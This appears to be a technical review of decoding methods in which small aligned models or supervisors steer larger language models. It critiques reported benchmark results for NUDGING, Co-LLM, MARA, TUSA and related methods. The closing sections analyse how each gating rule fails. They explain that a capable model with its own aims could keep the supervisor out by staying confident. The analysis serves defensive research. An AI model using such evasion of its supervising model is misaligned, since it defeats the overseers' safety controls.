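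Zhou and colleagues first used tuned and untuned versions of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to steer base models with up to eight billion parameters. A separate reward model scored the results. The search did much better than the offset on summaries of Reddit posts, but the offset did better on positive film reviews once they had chosen its best strength. They suggest that making a review positive takes only small changes, such as "love" for "hate", whereas improving a summary requires changes to longer stretches of text.

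Keeping several drafts also helped with summaries. In tests that steered GPT-2 XL, eight drafts with two continuations each had an average reward of 1.01, compared with −0.20 for one draft with 16 continuations. For film reviews, the single draft did slightly better, with 4.61 against 4.36. A summary may depend more on its overall plan, and keeping several drafts delays the choice of plan, much as Trautman's method keeps several paths open.

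Zhou and colleagues then tested the search on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own. The small tuned model, Zephyr-7B, won about 10% of comparisons. The win rates, corrected for answer length, were:

| Large model | Alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 16.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 27.2% |
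| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4% | 37.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 16.0% | 20.1% |

With the search, every combination scored higher than either of its models alone. The logit offset mostly scored between the small and large models. Picking the best of an equal number of complete answers did too, so the search's advantage did not come just from generating more text. But these large models had already learned to follow instructions, and the test measures GPT-4 Turbo's preferences, so it doesn't show whether the search would work with a capable untuned model or on problems with a correct answer.

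### Choosing a model at every token

*Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) switches between models that developers have already aligned for different purposes. At each token, it takes ten candidate tokens from each model and estimates the total reward for each candidate if the model that proposed it continued from there. It then subtracts a penalty for diverging from a reference model and picks the candidate with the highest score. In one example, two models separately calculated 10 + 10 + 10 − 30 as −10, while the combination reached the correct answer, 0.

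In seven experiments, GPT-4 rated Collab's answers at least as good as those of either model alone in 55–72% of comparisons. These figures include ties, so a method that was only equally good could also score above 50%, and the lower figures are weak evidence of an improvement. Switching between two similar models worked poorly, which suggests that the gains come from differences in what the models do well. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a limit on how far Collab can fall short of an ideal model, but this does not show that it beats the best single model. All the models were aligned, so the experiments provide little evidence about using Collab with a capable unaligned model.

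### Tests on newer models

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* removes the need for a shared vocabulary by converting each model's output into probabilities for the next byte, which in English is usually one letter. The method finds every token sequence that fits the text so far, groups these sequences by the byte that would come next, and adds up the probabilities in each group. It can then apply the offset to the byte probabilities, even if the models split words into tokens differently.

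In the test, OLMo2-1B-Instruct and its untuned version steered the base model Llama-3.1-8B:

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B alone | OLMo2-1B-Instruct alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 0.9% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| GSM8K, correct | 55.3% | 51.9% | 76.6% |
| MMLU, correct | 27.8% | 35.2% | 59.5% |

On GSM8K and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the combination beat the better of the two models by more than 20 percentage points. On AlpacaEval 2 it only matched the small model, although the paper describes the improvement over both models as consistent. The base model's 27.8% on MMLU is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the MMLU gain may come largely from getting it to answer the question properly.

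Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, obtained much weaker results. They tuned small models on 11 datasets, mostly for classifying text or answering multiple-choice questions, and used the offsets to steer another model from the same family. The average accuracies were:

| Steered model | Before tuning on the task | With offset | Small model, fully tuned | Steered model, fully tuned |
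|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 55.9% | 84.9% | 85.3% | 88.6% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 77.2% | 81.9% | 87.5% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 84.9% | 84.0% | 90.8% | 92.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 79.3% | 87.5% | 90.8% | 94.1% |

The fully tuned small model beat the offset in all four families. In two of them, Llama 2 and DeepSeek, the offset beat small models tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. With Qwen3-14B, the offset lowered the average. On CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 69.3%. As with code, a small model trained on the task may gain little from a larger model's general knowledge.

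Part of the problem is that the small model is trained without the large one. Consistent Proxy Tuning, which He and other researchers proposed in 2024, calculates the training error from the combined logits but changes only the small model's weights, so the small model learns corrections that suit the large one. In Xie and colleagues' tests, this method raised Qwen3-14B's average from 84.0% to 91.8%, and the combined system beat the fully tuned small model in three of the four model families. Consistent Proxy Tuning has to query the large model for every training example. Xie and colleagues reached similar accuracy with about 1.5% as many queries by training a statistical model to predict most of the large model's outputs.

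### Matching the small pair to the large model

Robotics researchers have also adopted the offset, and their experiments test the transfer assumption more directly. In *Proxy Policy Steering*, Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it on π0.5, the general robot policy in SAPS. π0.5 uses flow matching, which turns random noise into a movement in several steps. At each step, the program adds the difference between two small policies, each about 1% of π0.5's size. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) similarly steers a large flow-matching model with a small tuned model and its untuned counterpart.

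Ning and colleagues first trained a small policy to imitate π0.5 in situations from the new task. They then trained a copy of it on 50 demonstrations. The difference between the copy and the original steered π0.5, and raised its success rate by 55 percentage points on average over 12 tasks. Removing parts of this procedure lowered the success rate in simulation:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 64% |
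| Subtract π0.5 itself instead of its small imitation | 55% |
| Imitate only π0.5's final movements, not the steps towards them | 50% |
| Train the task policy from scratch instead of from the imitation | 48% |

Subtracting π0.5 itself turns the formula into a geometric blend of π0.5 and the small task policy, with w equal to the strength of the offset, here 0.4. The 9-point difference is therefore a direct comparison between an offset and a blend. When the researchers disturbed the robot partway through a task, the full method lost 7.8 percentage points and the version without the small imitation lost 26.1. Ning and colleagues argue that the small policies share errors, which subtraction removes, and that π0.5 keeps control wherever the small policies agree, including when recovering from failures that the demonstrations never showed.

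The Llama 2 pair meets only part of this standard. Meta tuned the 7B chat model from the 7B base model, so the two probably share many errors, but nobody trained the 7B base model to imitate the 70B base model. The robot results suggest that training it to do so on relevant prompts might improve the offset.

### Too little and too much strength

A program can multiply the offset by a strength before adding it. The two-token example then gives:

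| Strength | Combined logits | Probability of the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 and 1.0 | 73% |
| 0.4 | 1.4 and 1.4 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 and 2.0 | 18% |
| 2 | −1.0 and 3.0 | 2% |

In the exact version for whole answers, a strength of 2 imitates tuning with β cut in half, so the reward counts for twice as much. Too little strength leaves the large model's original behavior in place, while too much can go beyond what the small tuned model would do, as in the last row, where the probability is well below that model's 8%. At very high strengths, the program picks the token whose probability rose by the largest factor, even if both small models give it a low probability.

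Liu and colleagues varied the strength of the offset from 0.2 to 2.0 on TruthfulQA with the 13B model. The share of true answers rose throughout, but the share of informative ones peaked at 0.4, perhaps because a stronger offset made the model decline more questions. A developer who measured only truthfulness would choose a model that often refuses to answer.

*ProxyThinker* (2025) tested strengths from 0.1 to 1.5 on mathematics problems with images. All values up to 1.0 improved on the large model alone, and the best scored 40.3% on the MathVision benchmark, compared with 39.2% at the default setting. As the strength approached 1.5, the score moved towards the small model's. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) found a similar peak with offsets based on word statistics instead of a small model. A weak offset hardly changed the text, and a strong one favoured typical words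 that did not fit the context.

The best strength varies widely between tasks. Ning and colleagues found it was between 0.4 and 0.6 for robots, while Zhou and colleagues got their best results on film reviews at 4, the highest value they tried. All these tests used the same strength for every token in an answer.

Running three models also takes more time. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the small pair adds little computation when the large model is much bigger, but the added computation matters more when the models are similar in size. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026), which mixes logits across different vocabularies to make models safer, took 4.6 to 6.6 times as long as the unmodified models, in the same range as proxy-tuning. A faster setting took about twice as long as the unmodified models and kept about 80% of the safety benefit.

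Mitchell and colleagues sped up generation by having the small tuned model draft several tokens, which the other two models then checked together. Drafts of eight tokens raised the speed from about 6 tokens per second to 14 or 15 without changing the output. This works because the small tuned model and the full combination nearly agree on most tokens. In an answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, the combination made large changes at only a few points, including the number of calories.

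## Language-model tests that intervene only at selected tokens

If tuning changes only a few words of an answer, a program does not need to combine two models at every token. In the methods below, one model usually writes alone, and a gate determines where the other takes part. This can save computation, and the robot trials suggest that well-timed help can also work better than constant help. The methods differ mainly in the criterion the gate uses.

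### Writing where the capable model is unsure

Fei and colleagues based their method, NUDGING, on a comparison of large base models with their tuned versions. When the base model gave its top token a probability below 0.1, the two versions disagreed about the next token more than 90% of the time. Only 11% of all positions had a top probability below 0.5, but these included over 80% of the positions where tuning mattered most. The base model's uncertainty is therefore a fairly good predictor of where tuning would have changed the text.

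As an arbitration rule, NUDGING is a switch:

w = 1 if the capable model's top probability is below γ, and 0 otherwise

The threshold γ was 0.4 for Llama 2 and 0.3 for Gemma 2 and OLMo. The capable model drafts several tokens, and the program keeps those before the first uncertain position. The program then inserts one word from the aligned model and returns control to the capable model. The aligned model also determines where the answer ends. At each intervention it writes a short continuation, and if that continuation finishes the answer, the program uses all of it and stops.

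The aligned model usually supplied about 10% of the tokens, mostly formatting and transition words. The average scores on 11 benchmarks, in percent, were:

| Family (large and small model) | Large, untuned | Small, tuned | Combination | Large, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B and 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 (27B and 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7B and 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

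Across the 33 individual results, the combination beat the better of its two models 24 times, tied twice and lost seven times, four of them with OLMo.

The largest gain was on joining the last letters of several words. The large Gemma model solved 6.7% of these problems and the small one 4.7%, while the combination solved 86.0%. On questions about whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, the combination scored 42.7% and the large tuned Gemma model scored 11.3%. The tuned model scored lower because it tended to answer that the chance was 50%. Both scores are below the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

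NUDGING also did better than two methods that adjust every token, proxy-tuning and a linear blend of each model's five most likely tokens with w at 0.5. On 200 questions from each benchmark, NUDGING beat the blend by 5 to 10 percentage points and proxy-tuning by about 5 to 10. It was also much faster, adding about 15% to the large model's running time in an efficient implementation.

The program passes whole words between the models, so they can come from different families. The large Gemma model reached 65.3% on GSM8K with help from Llama-2-7b-chat, which scored 25.5% alone. A larger base model helped a lot, but a larger aligned model added little.

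However, a base model's low score without examples can understate its ability. In Fei and colleagues' test, which gave no examples, Gemma-2-27B scored 6.7% on GSM8K alone and 74.6% with NUDGING. *Well Begun is Half Done* (Song, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same base model scored 82.6% with four worked examples in the prompt. On this benchmark, then, much of NUDGING's gain came from getting the base model to answer in a suitable way, which a good prompt can also do.

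Fei and colleagues tried a prompt with three general-purpose examples of helpful answers. Its average score on the 11 benchmarks was 10 to 25 points below NUDGING's, but with Llama 2 and Gemma 2 it did slightly better than NUDGING on open-ended requests.

### Writing only the opening

In Weak-to-Strong Decoding, Song and colleagues let the small aligned model write the beginning of the answer and the large unaligned model write the rest. They had found that base models rarely start an answer well but do much better when continuing from a good opening.

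The capable model reads the draft and calculates the probability it would have given each token. The program hands over when

(p₁ · p₂ · … · p₆)^(1/6) ≥ 0.8

where p₁ to p₆ are its probabilities for the last six drafted tokens. So w is 1 until the handover and 0 afterwards. Averaging over six tokens keeps one unusual word from deciding the matter, much as a filter prevents chattering. If five of the probabilities are 0.9 and the sixth is 0.6, the average is 0.84 and the capable model takes over. If the sixth is 0.2, the average is 0.70 and the aligned model keeps writing.

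The aligned model was Pilot-3B, a three-billion-parameter Llama model that Song and colleagues had tuned further on human preferences. They tested it on HH-RLHF, which contains requests for testing helpfulness and harmlessness, and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, among others. The results were:

| Test | Llama-3.1-70B alone | With drafted opening | Gemma-2-27B alone | With drafted opening |
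|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness win rate | 47.7% | 98.5% | 38.4% | 98.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected win rate | 2.5% | 23.7% | 3.3% | 23.3% |
| GSM8K, correct | 82.3% | 82.5% | 82.6% | 85.5% |
| HumanEval, correct | 51.8% | 53.0% | 62.8% | 65.9% |

The gains in harmlessness and preference are large, but Song and colleagues' main comparison does not include Pilot-3B alone. Pilot-3B may have written some HH-RLHF answers completely, because the draft could be up to 512 tokens long, which was also the limit for a whole answer. On AlpacaEval 2, scores rose when stricter settings made Pilot-3B write more of each answer. The gains on HumanEval are only two and five problems.

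In one test, the combined models did clearly worse than the better model alone. Pilot-3B scored 77.3% on GSM8K by itself and Gemma-2-2B scored 33.6%, but together they reached only 39.1%. On mathematics problems the handover usually came early, so the weaker model did most of the calculation. The gate measures whether the opening is predictable to the second model, which is a poor guide to whether that model can finish the problem. Du and colleagues' robots had a similar difficulty until the arbitration rule took account of the robots' ability as well as the task.

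### Learning when to switch

Shen, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Decode Collaboratively with Multiple Language Models*, trained the gate instead of choosing a rule. In their method, Co-LLM, a small tuned model generates text by default, and a larger model generates some of the tokens. The gate is one extra layer on the small model. It converts that model's internal representation of the text so far into a probability g of handing the next token to the larger model.

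During training, the program maximises the probability of each correct token under a linear blend:

p(token) = (1 − g) · p_small(token) + g · p_large(token)

The authority weight w is therefore 1 − g. Suppose the small model gives the correct token a probability of 0.1 and the large one gives it 0.8. The blended probability is 0.24 when g is 0.2 and 0.59 when g is 0.7. Training raises g where the large model does better and lowers it where the small model does better. It also changes the small model, which can leave difficult tokens to the large one. When the program generates an answer, it uses only one model for each token, the large model if g is above a threshold and the small model otherwise.

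Shen and colleagues paired a tuned Llama-2-7B with the untuned 70B model. Besides GSM8K and AlpacaEval, an earlier version of AlpacaEval 2, they used MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, and BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. The scores were:

| Test | Small, tuned | Large, untuned | Co-LLM | Proxy-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 69.3 | 11.6 | 71.9 | 72.3 |
| GSM8K | 34.5 | 13.5 | 45.0 | 52.5 |
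| MATH | 7.6 | 2.1 | 15.1 | 17.3 |
| BioASQ | 33.0 | 30.8 | 36.5 | 38.1 |

Co-LLM beat the better of its two models on all four tests. Proxy-tuning scored higher than Co-LLM, but it runs three models at every token, and its advantage depended on a well-matched pair of small models. With Llemma-34B, a model specialised in mathematics, proxy-tuning reached 58.5 on GSM8K using a small Llemma pair but only 30.0 using a small Llama pair. Co-LLM reached 43.5 with a small Llama model.

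The GSM8K score depended heavily on when the program switched models. When the program chose between the models at random for each token, the score fell to 17.0, half of what the small model scored alone. Letting the more confident model write each token gave 38.0, and a fixed set of switching points chosen before training gave 40.0.

Shen and colleagues also varied how often the small model handed over to the large one, and intermediate rates gave the best results. In one example, asked to compute a³ · a² for a = 5, the small model alone answered 125. With Llemma writing 40% of the tokens, the pair reached the correct answer, 3125. Llemma alone did not answer because it had not been tuned to follow instructions.

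A single bad token from the untuned model can also spoil an answer. While writing a recipe, the large model split the word "chopped" in two, and the text then repeated lines of chopped ingredients. The gate never corrected the split. Shen and colleagues suggest letting the program go back and rewrite, as MixReasoning does.

### Blending behind the same gate

Letting the aligned model write whenever the capable one is unsure works badly if the aligned model is unsure too. Gan and colleagues therefore developed BlendIn, which keeps NUDGING's gate but replaces the switch with a linear blend. If the capable model's top probability is 0.4 or more, it writes alone. Otherwise the weight is

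w = min(1, a / (a + c) + 0.1 · p_capable(t))

where a is the aligned model's top probability, c is the capable model's top probability, and t is the aligned model's first choice. The last term gives the aligned model slightly more weight if the capable model also finds its choice plausible. If a is 0.6, c is 0.3 and the capable model gives t a probability of 0.1, w is about 0.68. The program then picks the token with the highest blended probability.

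BlendIn's formula often selects the same token as NUDGING. If neither model gives the other's first choice any probability, the aligned model's choice scores a²/(a + c) and the capable model's scores c²/(a + c), so the more confident model's choice scores higher. The gate opens only when c is below 0.4, so the aligned model's choice scores higher whenever a is at least 0.4. BlendIn is most likely to differ from NUDGING when the aligned model also has low confidence, or when both models give a third token a fairly high probability.

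Gan and colleagues say the weights account for the quality of the guidance, but a and c measure only confidence. If the aligned model is confidently wrong, as it could be with the plus sign in their example, the formula gives it more weight.

The headline improvement of up to 50% over NUDGING comes from XSTest, a set of prompts for testing when models refuse. With a small Llama model guiding a larger Gemma model, the score rose from 0.10 to 0.15, or five more prompts out of a sample of 100. A reported gain of 33% was a change from 0.03 to 0.04, or one prompt.

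Gan and colleagues compared BlendIn with NUDGING on the full test sets of three benchmarks, using three pairs of models. The two methods scored the same in six of the nine comparisons, and BlendIn scored 0.01 or 0.02 higher in the other three. The 95% confidence intervals ranged from ±0.024 to ±0.062, so the tests give no firm evidence that BlendIn is better.

The XSTest figures are also inconsistent. With the small Llama model guiding Gemma, NUDGING scored 0.10 on the sample and 0.90 on the full set. Random sampling could not plausibly produce that difference, so the scoring or the choice of prompts must have changed. In the table based on samples, the small Llama and Gemma models scored 0.94 and 0.96 alone, while BlendIn scored 0.12 and 0.14 when each guided a larger model of its own family. Inconsistent scoring is a more likely explanation than the combination destroying almost all of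 the small models' good behaviour, because the fully tuned large models scored only 0.14–0.15 in the same table.

The other benchmarks give clearer examples of combinations that scored lower than one of their models did alone. On TruthfulQA, a small Qwen model scored 0.48 alone and 0.42 when it guided Gemma through BlendIn. The untuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.58 alone, but 0.50 or 0.51 when combined with each of the three small models.

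### High intervention rates and poor results

Before testing BlendIn, Gan and colleagues ran NUDGING with nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on six datasets. Model pairs with higher intervention rates tended to score worse, and the correlation was statistically significant on three of the datasets (GSM8K, TruthfulQA and XSTest). Results were generally worse when the aligned model supplied more than about 20% of the tokens, though the exact level varied by dataset. This 20% includes both right and wrong interventions, whereas the 16% threshold from the robot-arm study is an error rate.

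Gan and colleagues propose a feedback loop to explain the pattern. When the capable model is unsure, the aligned model makes a poor suggestion, and the resulting text makes the capable model unsure again. In their account, bad guidance causes both the low score and the high intervention rate, rather than the high rate causing the low score.

To test whether fewer interventions would help, they rejected all guidance once the rate passed 15%. The numbers of correct answers on 100 GSM8K problems were:

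| Small model → large model | NUDGING | NUDGING with a 15% cap | BlendIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen → Llama | 27 | 25 | 31 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 54 | 46 | 56 |
| Gemma → Llama | 59 | 55 | 60 |
| Llama → Gemma | 67 | 58 | 67 |

The cap lowered every score, so the rejected interventions probably helped more than they hurt, even for the pairs with high intervention rates. The last pair's score fell by nine answers even though its average rate was already below 15%, possibly because interventions cluster near the start of an answer, where a few of them can push the running rate above the cap.

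A second kind of filter also failed. It accepted the aligned model's token only if the capable model ranked that token highly and was less confident than the aligned model. On GSM8K, this filter reduced the score of the small Gemma model paired with a larger Gemma model from 66 to 41.

These results are evidence against the idea that a high intervention rate is harmful in itself. They do not rule out the feedback loop, because the cap removes only later interventions. An early bad suggestion would stay in the text and could start the loop before the cap takes effect.

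The choice of models could also explain the correlation. Three small models and three large ones give only nine pairs, and the pairs share models, so they are not independent. The pairs guided by Qwen had high intervention rates on every task, and some had poor scores. If the small Qwen model was a bad guide, it alone could have produced much of the pattern. Even among those pairs, the rate did not predict the score well. On the full GSM8K test, Qwen supplied 22.4% of the tokens when guiding Llama and 23.5% when guiding Gemma, but the scores were 0.29 and 0.50.

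Gan and colleagues also checked whether the small models were suggesting words that the large ones would never use, and found no significant correlation with performance. But with nine pairs, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.67 in either direction to be significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate one.

A better test would change the intervention rate while keeping the same two models. Gan and colleagues did this for BlendIn with Qwen and Llama by raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5, which should make interventions more frequent. The score rose from 0.25 to 0.32 on GSM8K, from 0.42 to 0.44 on TruthfulQA and from 0.50 to 0.55 on XSTest. If intervention were harmful, the scores should have fallen. However, at the default threshold of 0.4, the scores were 0.12 on GSM8K and 0.30 on TruthfulQA, while the main results for the same pair and full test sets were 0.29 and 0.47.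 This difference is large and unexplained, so these figures cannot settle whether intervention is harmful.

A high intervention rate may still be a useful warning. A developer can measure the rate on a few unlabelled questions and look more closely at any pair of models with a high one, but this should not replace testing the answers.

### Supervising every token or only some

The supervisor can also be far smaller than a language model. *Token-level Accept or Reject* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents MARA, a method that uses a network with four million parameters. The network takes as input the large model's internal representation of the text with a proposed token added, and accepts or rejects that token. If it rejects the most likely token, it evaluates the second most likely, and so on. If it rejects all the candidates before the last, the program uses the last one.

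MARA checks every token but leaves most unchanged. In one set of tests, the network accepted the large model's first choice for 66–74% of tokens, and more than 95% of the tokens it accepted were among the large model's top three choices. The large models were already tuned to follow instructions, so these experiments test whether a supervisor can improve a partly aligned model rather than a base model.

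Zhang and colleagues scored the answers with two other models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. An answer won if it was better on both measures and lost if it was worse on both. The preference rate is wins minus losses, divided by the number of prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, MARA had a preference rate of +39.7% against the model alone on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety prompts.

The preference rate can hide a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. An answer that is more helpful but less harmless raises the helpfulness rate by as much as it lowers the harmlessness rate. Leaving aside ties on a single measure, the preference rate is therefore the average of the two rates. With Mistral-7B-v0.3, MARA's preference rate was +17.1%, but harmlessness rose by 50.8% and helpfulness fell by 17.4%.

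Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, found that MARA's network was close to maximum uncertainty at most tokens, on both safety and general tests, and that its judgements were often little better than chance. Their method, TUSA, therefore uses the network only at some tokens, which it selects using two quantities.

**Confidence** is C = log 2 − H, where H is the entropy of the network's choice between accepting and rejecting, a measure of its uncertainty. C is 0 when the two are equally likely, about 0.02 when one has a probability of 60%, and 0.37 when one has a probability of 90%.

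**Salience** (S) is a number from 0 to 1 that is higher for tokens that appear in fewer documents. For example, "trafficking" scores high and "the" scores close to 0.

The gate opens when the product is large compared with recent tokens:

C · S ≥ α · (average of C · S over the last 10 tokens)

Suppose the recent average is 0.01 and α is 0.5, so the threshold is 0.005. A fairly rare word with an S of 0.6 opens the gate even if the network is only 60% sure, because C is then 0.02 and the product, 0.012, is above the threshold. A common word with an S of 0.05 needs a C of at least 0.1, so the network must be at least 72% sure. This could be a problem for words such as "not", which are common but can reverse the meaning of a safety instruction. Zhu and colleagues reply that high confidence can make up for low salience.

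The moving threshold adapts to the text, but it weakens the idea of trusting the supervisor only when it is certain. If the supervisor's confidence were half as high at every token, both sides of the formula would halve and the gate would open at the same places. In 13 of 15 safety tests, Zhu and colleagues set α at 0.6 or lower, so the gate could open for a token whose score was well below the recent average.

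### What TUSA gained and lost

TUSA used the supervisor for 27–67% of tokens, depending on the model and the test, and skipped it for about half of all tokens on average. Skipping it made little difference to speed, because the large model's calculations took about 94% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues report gains over MARA of up to 15.6% on safety tests and 12.0% on general ones. Both figures are preference rates. The separate results on PKU-SafeRLHF and on BeaverTails, another set of safety prompts, were:

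| Large model | SafeRLHF: helpfulness | SafeRLHF: harmlessness | BeaverTails: helpfulness | BeaverTails: harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | +36.2 | −5.5 | +28.3 | −11.6 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | +13.6 | +4.5 | +28.9 | −19.6 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | +6.0 | −1.5 | +7.1 | −10.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +3.0 | +3.5 | −2.0 | +12.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +3.0 | +4.0 | +8.0 | −0.6 |

The 15.6% gain is the first row's result on SafeRLHF. TUSA's answers were more helpful than MARA's in 135 cases and less helpful in 63, but more harmless in 94 and less harmless in 105. The largest "safety" gain therefore came from helpfulness, while harmlessness fell slightly. Across the three Mistral models and three safety datasets, helpfulness rose in all nine comparisons and harmlessness fell in eight. With the Llama models, harmlessness improved in five of six comparisons.

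The 12.0% gain is better supported. It came from Llama-3.2-3B on JustEval, a mixture of ordinary requests and safety prompts, where helpfulness rose by 17.4% and harmlessness by 7.2%. JustEval had only 167 prompts and SafeRLHF had 199, so the 15.6% result has a 95% margin of error of about nine percentage points, and many of the smaller gains could be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues report that most of their safety-test results are statistically significant, but they based this on three repeated trials, which do not show how much the scores would change with other prompts.

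TUSA beat a version that used the supervisor equally often but at random tokens, by an average of 7.9 points on SafeRLHF and 12.2 on BeaverTails, so the choice of tokens mattered. When Zhu and colleagues removed salience and kept only confidence, the gain over MARA fell from 4.5–11.0% to 0–4.5%. Choosing rarer words apparently contributed more than choosing tokens where the supervisor was confident, though they did not test salience alone.

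MARA also seems to have been much weaker in this study than in the original one. Zhang and colleagues found a preference rate of +39.7% for MARA over Llama-3.1-8B alone. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, TUSA beat MARA by 3.5% but scored only +9.1% against Llama-3.1-8B alone. The two studies may have trained their supervisors differently, since Zhang and colleagues list 20,000 training episodes and Zhu and colleagues list at most 2,100. A weaker supervisor makes more mistakes for a gate to filter out, so the comparison may overstate how much TUSA would improve a good one.

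### Whose uncertainty opens the gate

The gates fail in different circumstances because they depend on different models:

| Method | When the aligned model or supervisor takes part | What sets the gate |
|---|---|---|
| NUDGING and BlendIn | When the capable model is unsure | Capable model's top probability |
| Weak-to-Strong Decoding | Until the capable model finds the opening likely | Capable model's probabilities for the draft |
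| Co-LLM | Unless the small model hands over | A trained layer on the small model |
| TUSA | When a confident judgement coincides with a rare word | Supervisor's confidence and word frequency |

Intervening where the capable model is uncertain suits an ordinary base model. Its training data continues questions in many ways, including with more questions, so the model tends to be uncertain at the start of an answer, which is also where a refusal usually begins. This may be why Fei and colleagues found that NUDGING made base models much safer. The rule also preserves the capable model's knowledge, because it doesn't change the output where that model is confident of a fact or a step in a calculation.

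But the rule gives no protection when the capable model is confident in a harmful token. Suppose it gives that token a probability of 0.95, while the aligned model gives it 0.001 and gives a refusal 0.9. NUDGING and BlendIn would not bring in the aligned model, so the program would write the harmful token. A linear blend at every token, with a weight w of 0.8 on the aligned model, would give the refusal at least 0.72 and the harmful token about 0.19, so greedy decoding would choose the refusal.

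Even without hostile intent, a base model that has begun a dangerous answer may be confident enough of the next words to keep the gate closed, as it may be when continuing a solution built on a wrong formula. A capable model with its own aims could exclude the aligned model completely by keeping its top probability above 0.4. It would not need to predict the aligned model's proposals, which it would have to do to defeat a geometric blend.

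Weak-to-Strong Decoding protects the opening of the answer better, because the aligned model always writes it. But once the capable model assigns a high probability to six drafted tokens in a row, it writes the rest of the answer, and the aligned model cannot intervene if the text later becomes harmful.

In Co-LLM, the small model decides which model generates each token, so the large model can influence that decision only through the text. But training rewards accurate prediction rather than safety, so the small model learns to hand over where the large one knows more. In a question about a dangerous chemical, that could be the token that needs supervision.

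TUSA can intervene even when the large model is confident, because its gate does not depend on that model's top probability. TUSA relies instead on the supervisor's confidence being calibrated, meaning that judgements made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Zhu and colleagues adjusted this confidence with a temperature setting chosen on separate validation data, but did not report how often confident judgements were correct. A supervisor that was confidently wrong would open the gate and make the answer worse. A supervisor that was unsure about an unfamiliar danger would probably leave the gate closed.

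A safer gate could use both models. The aligned model would take over if the capable model's uncertainty was high, or if the aligned model gave the proposed token a probability below a threshold such as 0.01. Fei and colleagues suggest adding information from the aligned model to their gate, though not this particular rule. The aligned model would have to process every token, but it can check a drafted passage in one pass, which is much faster than generating it token by token.

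A small model also gives low probabilities to correct technical terms it has not learned. Setting the limit at 0.01 would catch the confidently harmful token in the example, but it might also replace the name of the right medicine with a more familiar wrong one. When a low probability is the only evidence against a word, the program could run a longer check instead of substituting the aligned model's choice. A useful experiment would train a large model to be confidently harmful on some subjects and confidently correct on equally obscure ones, then measure how often each gate opened on both kinds of subject.
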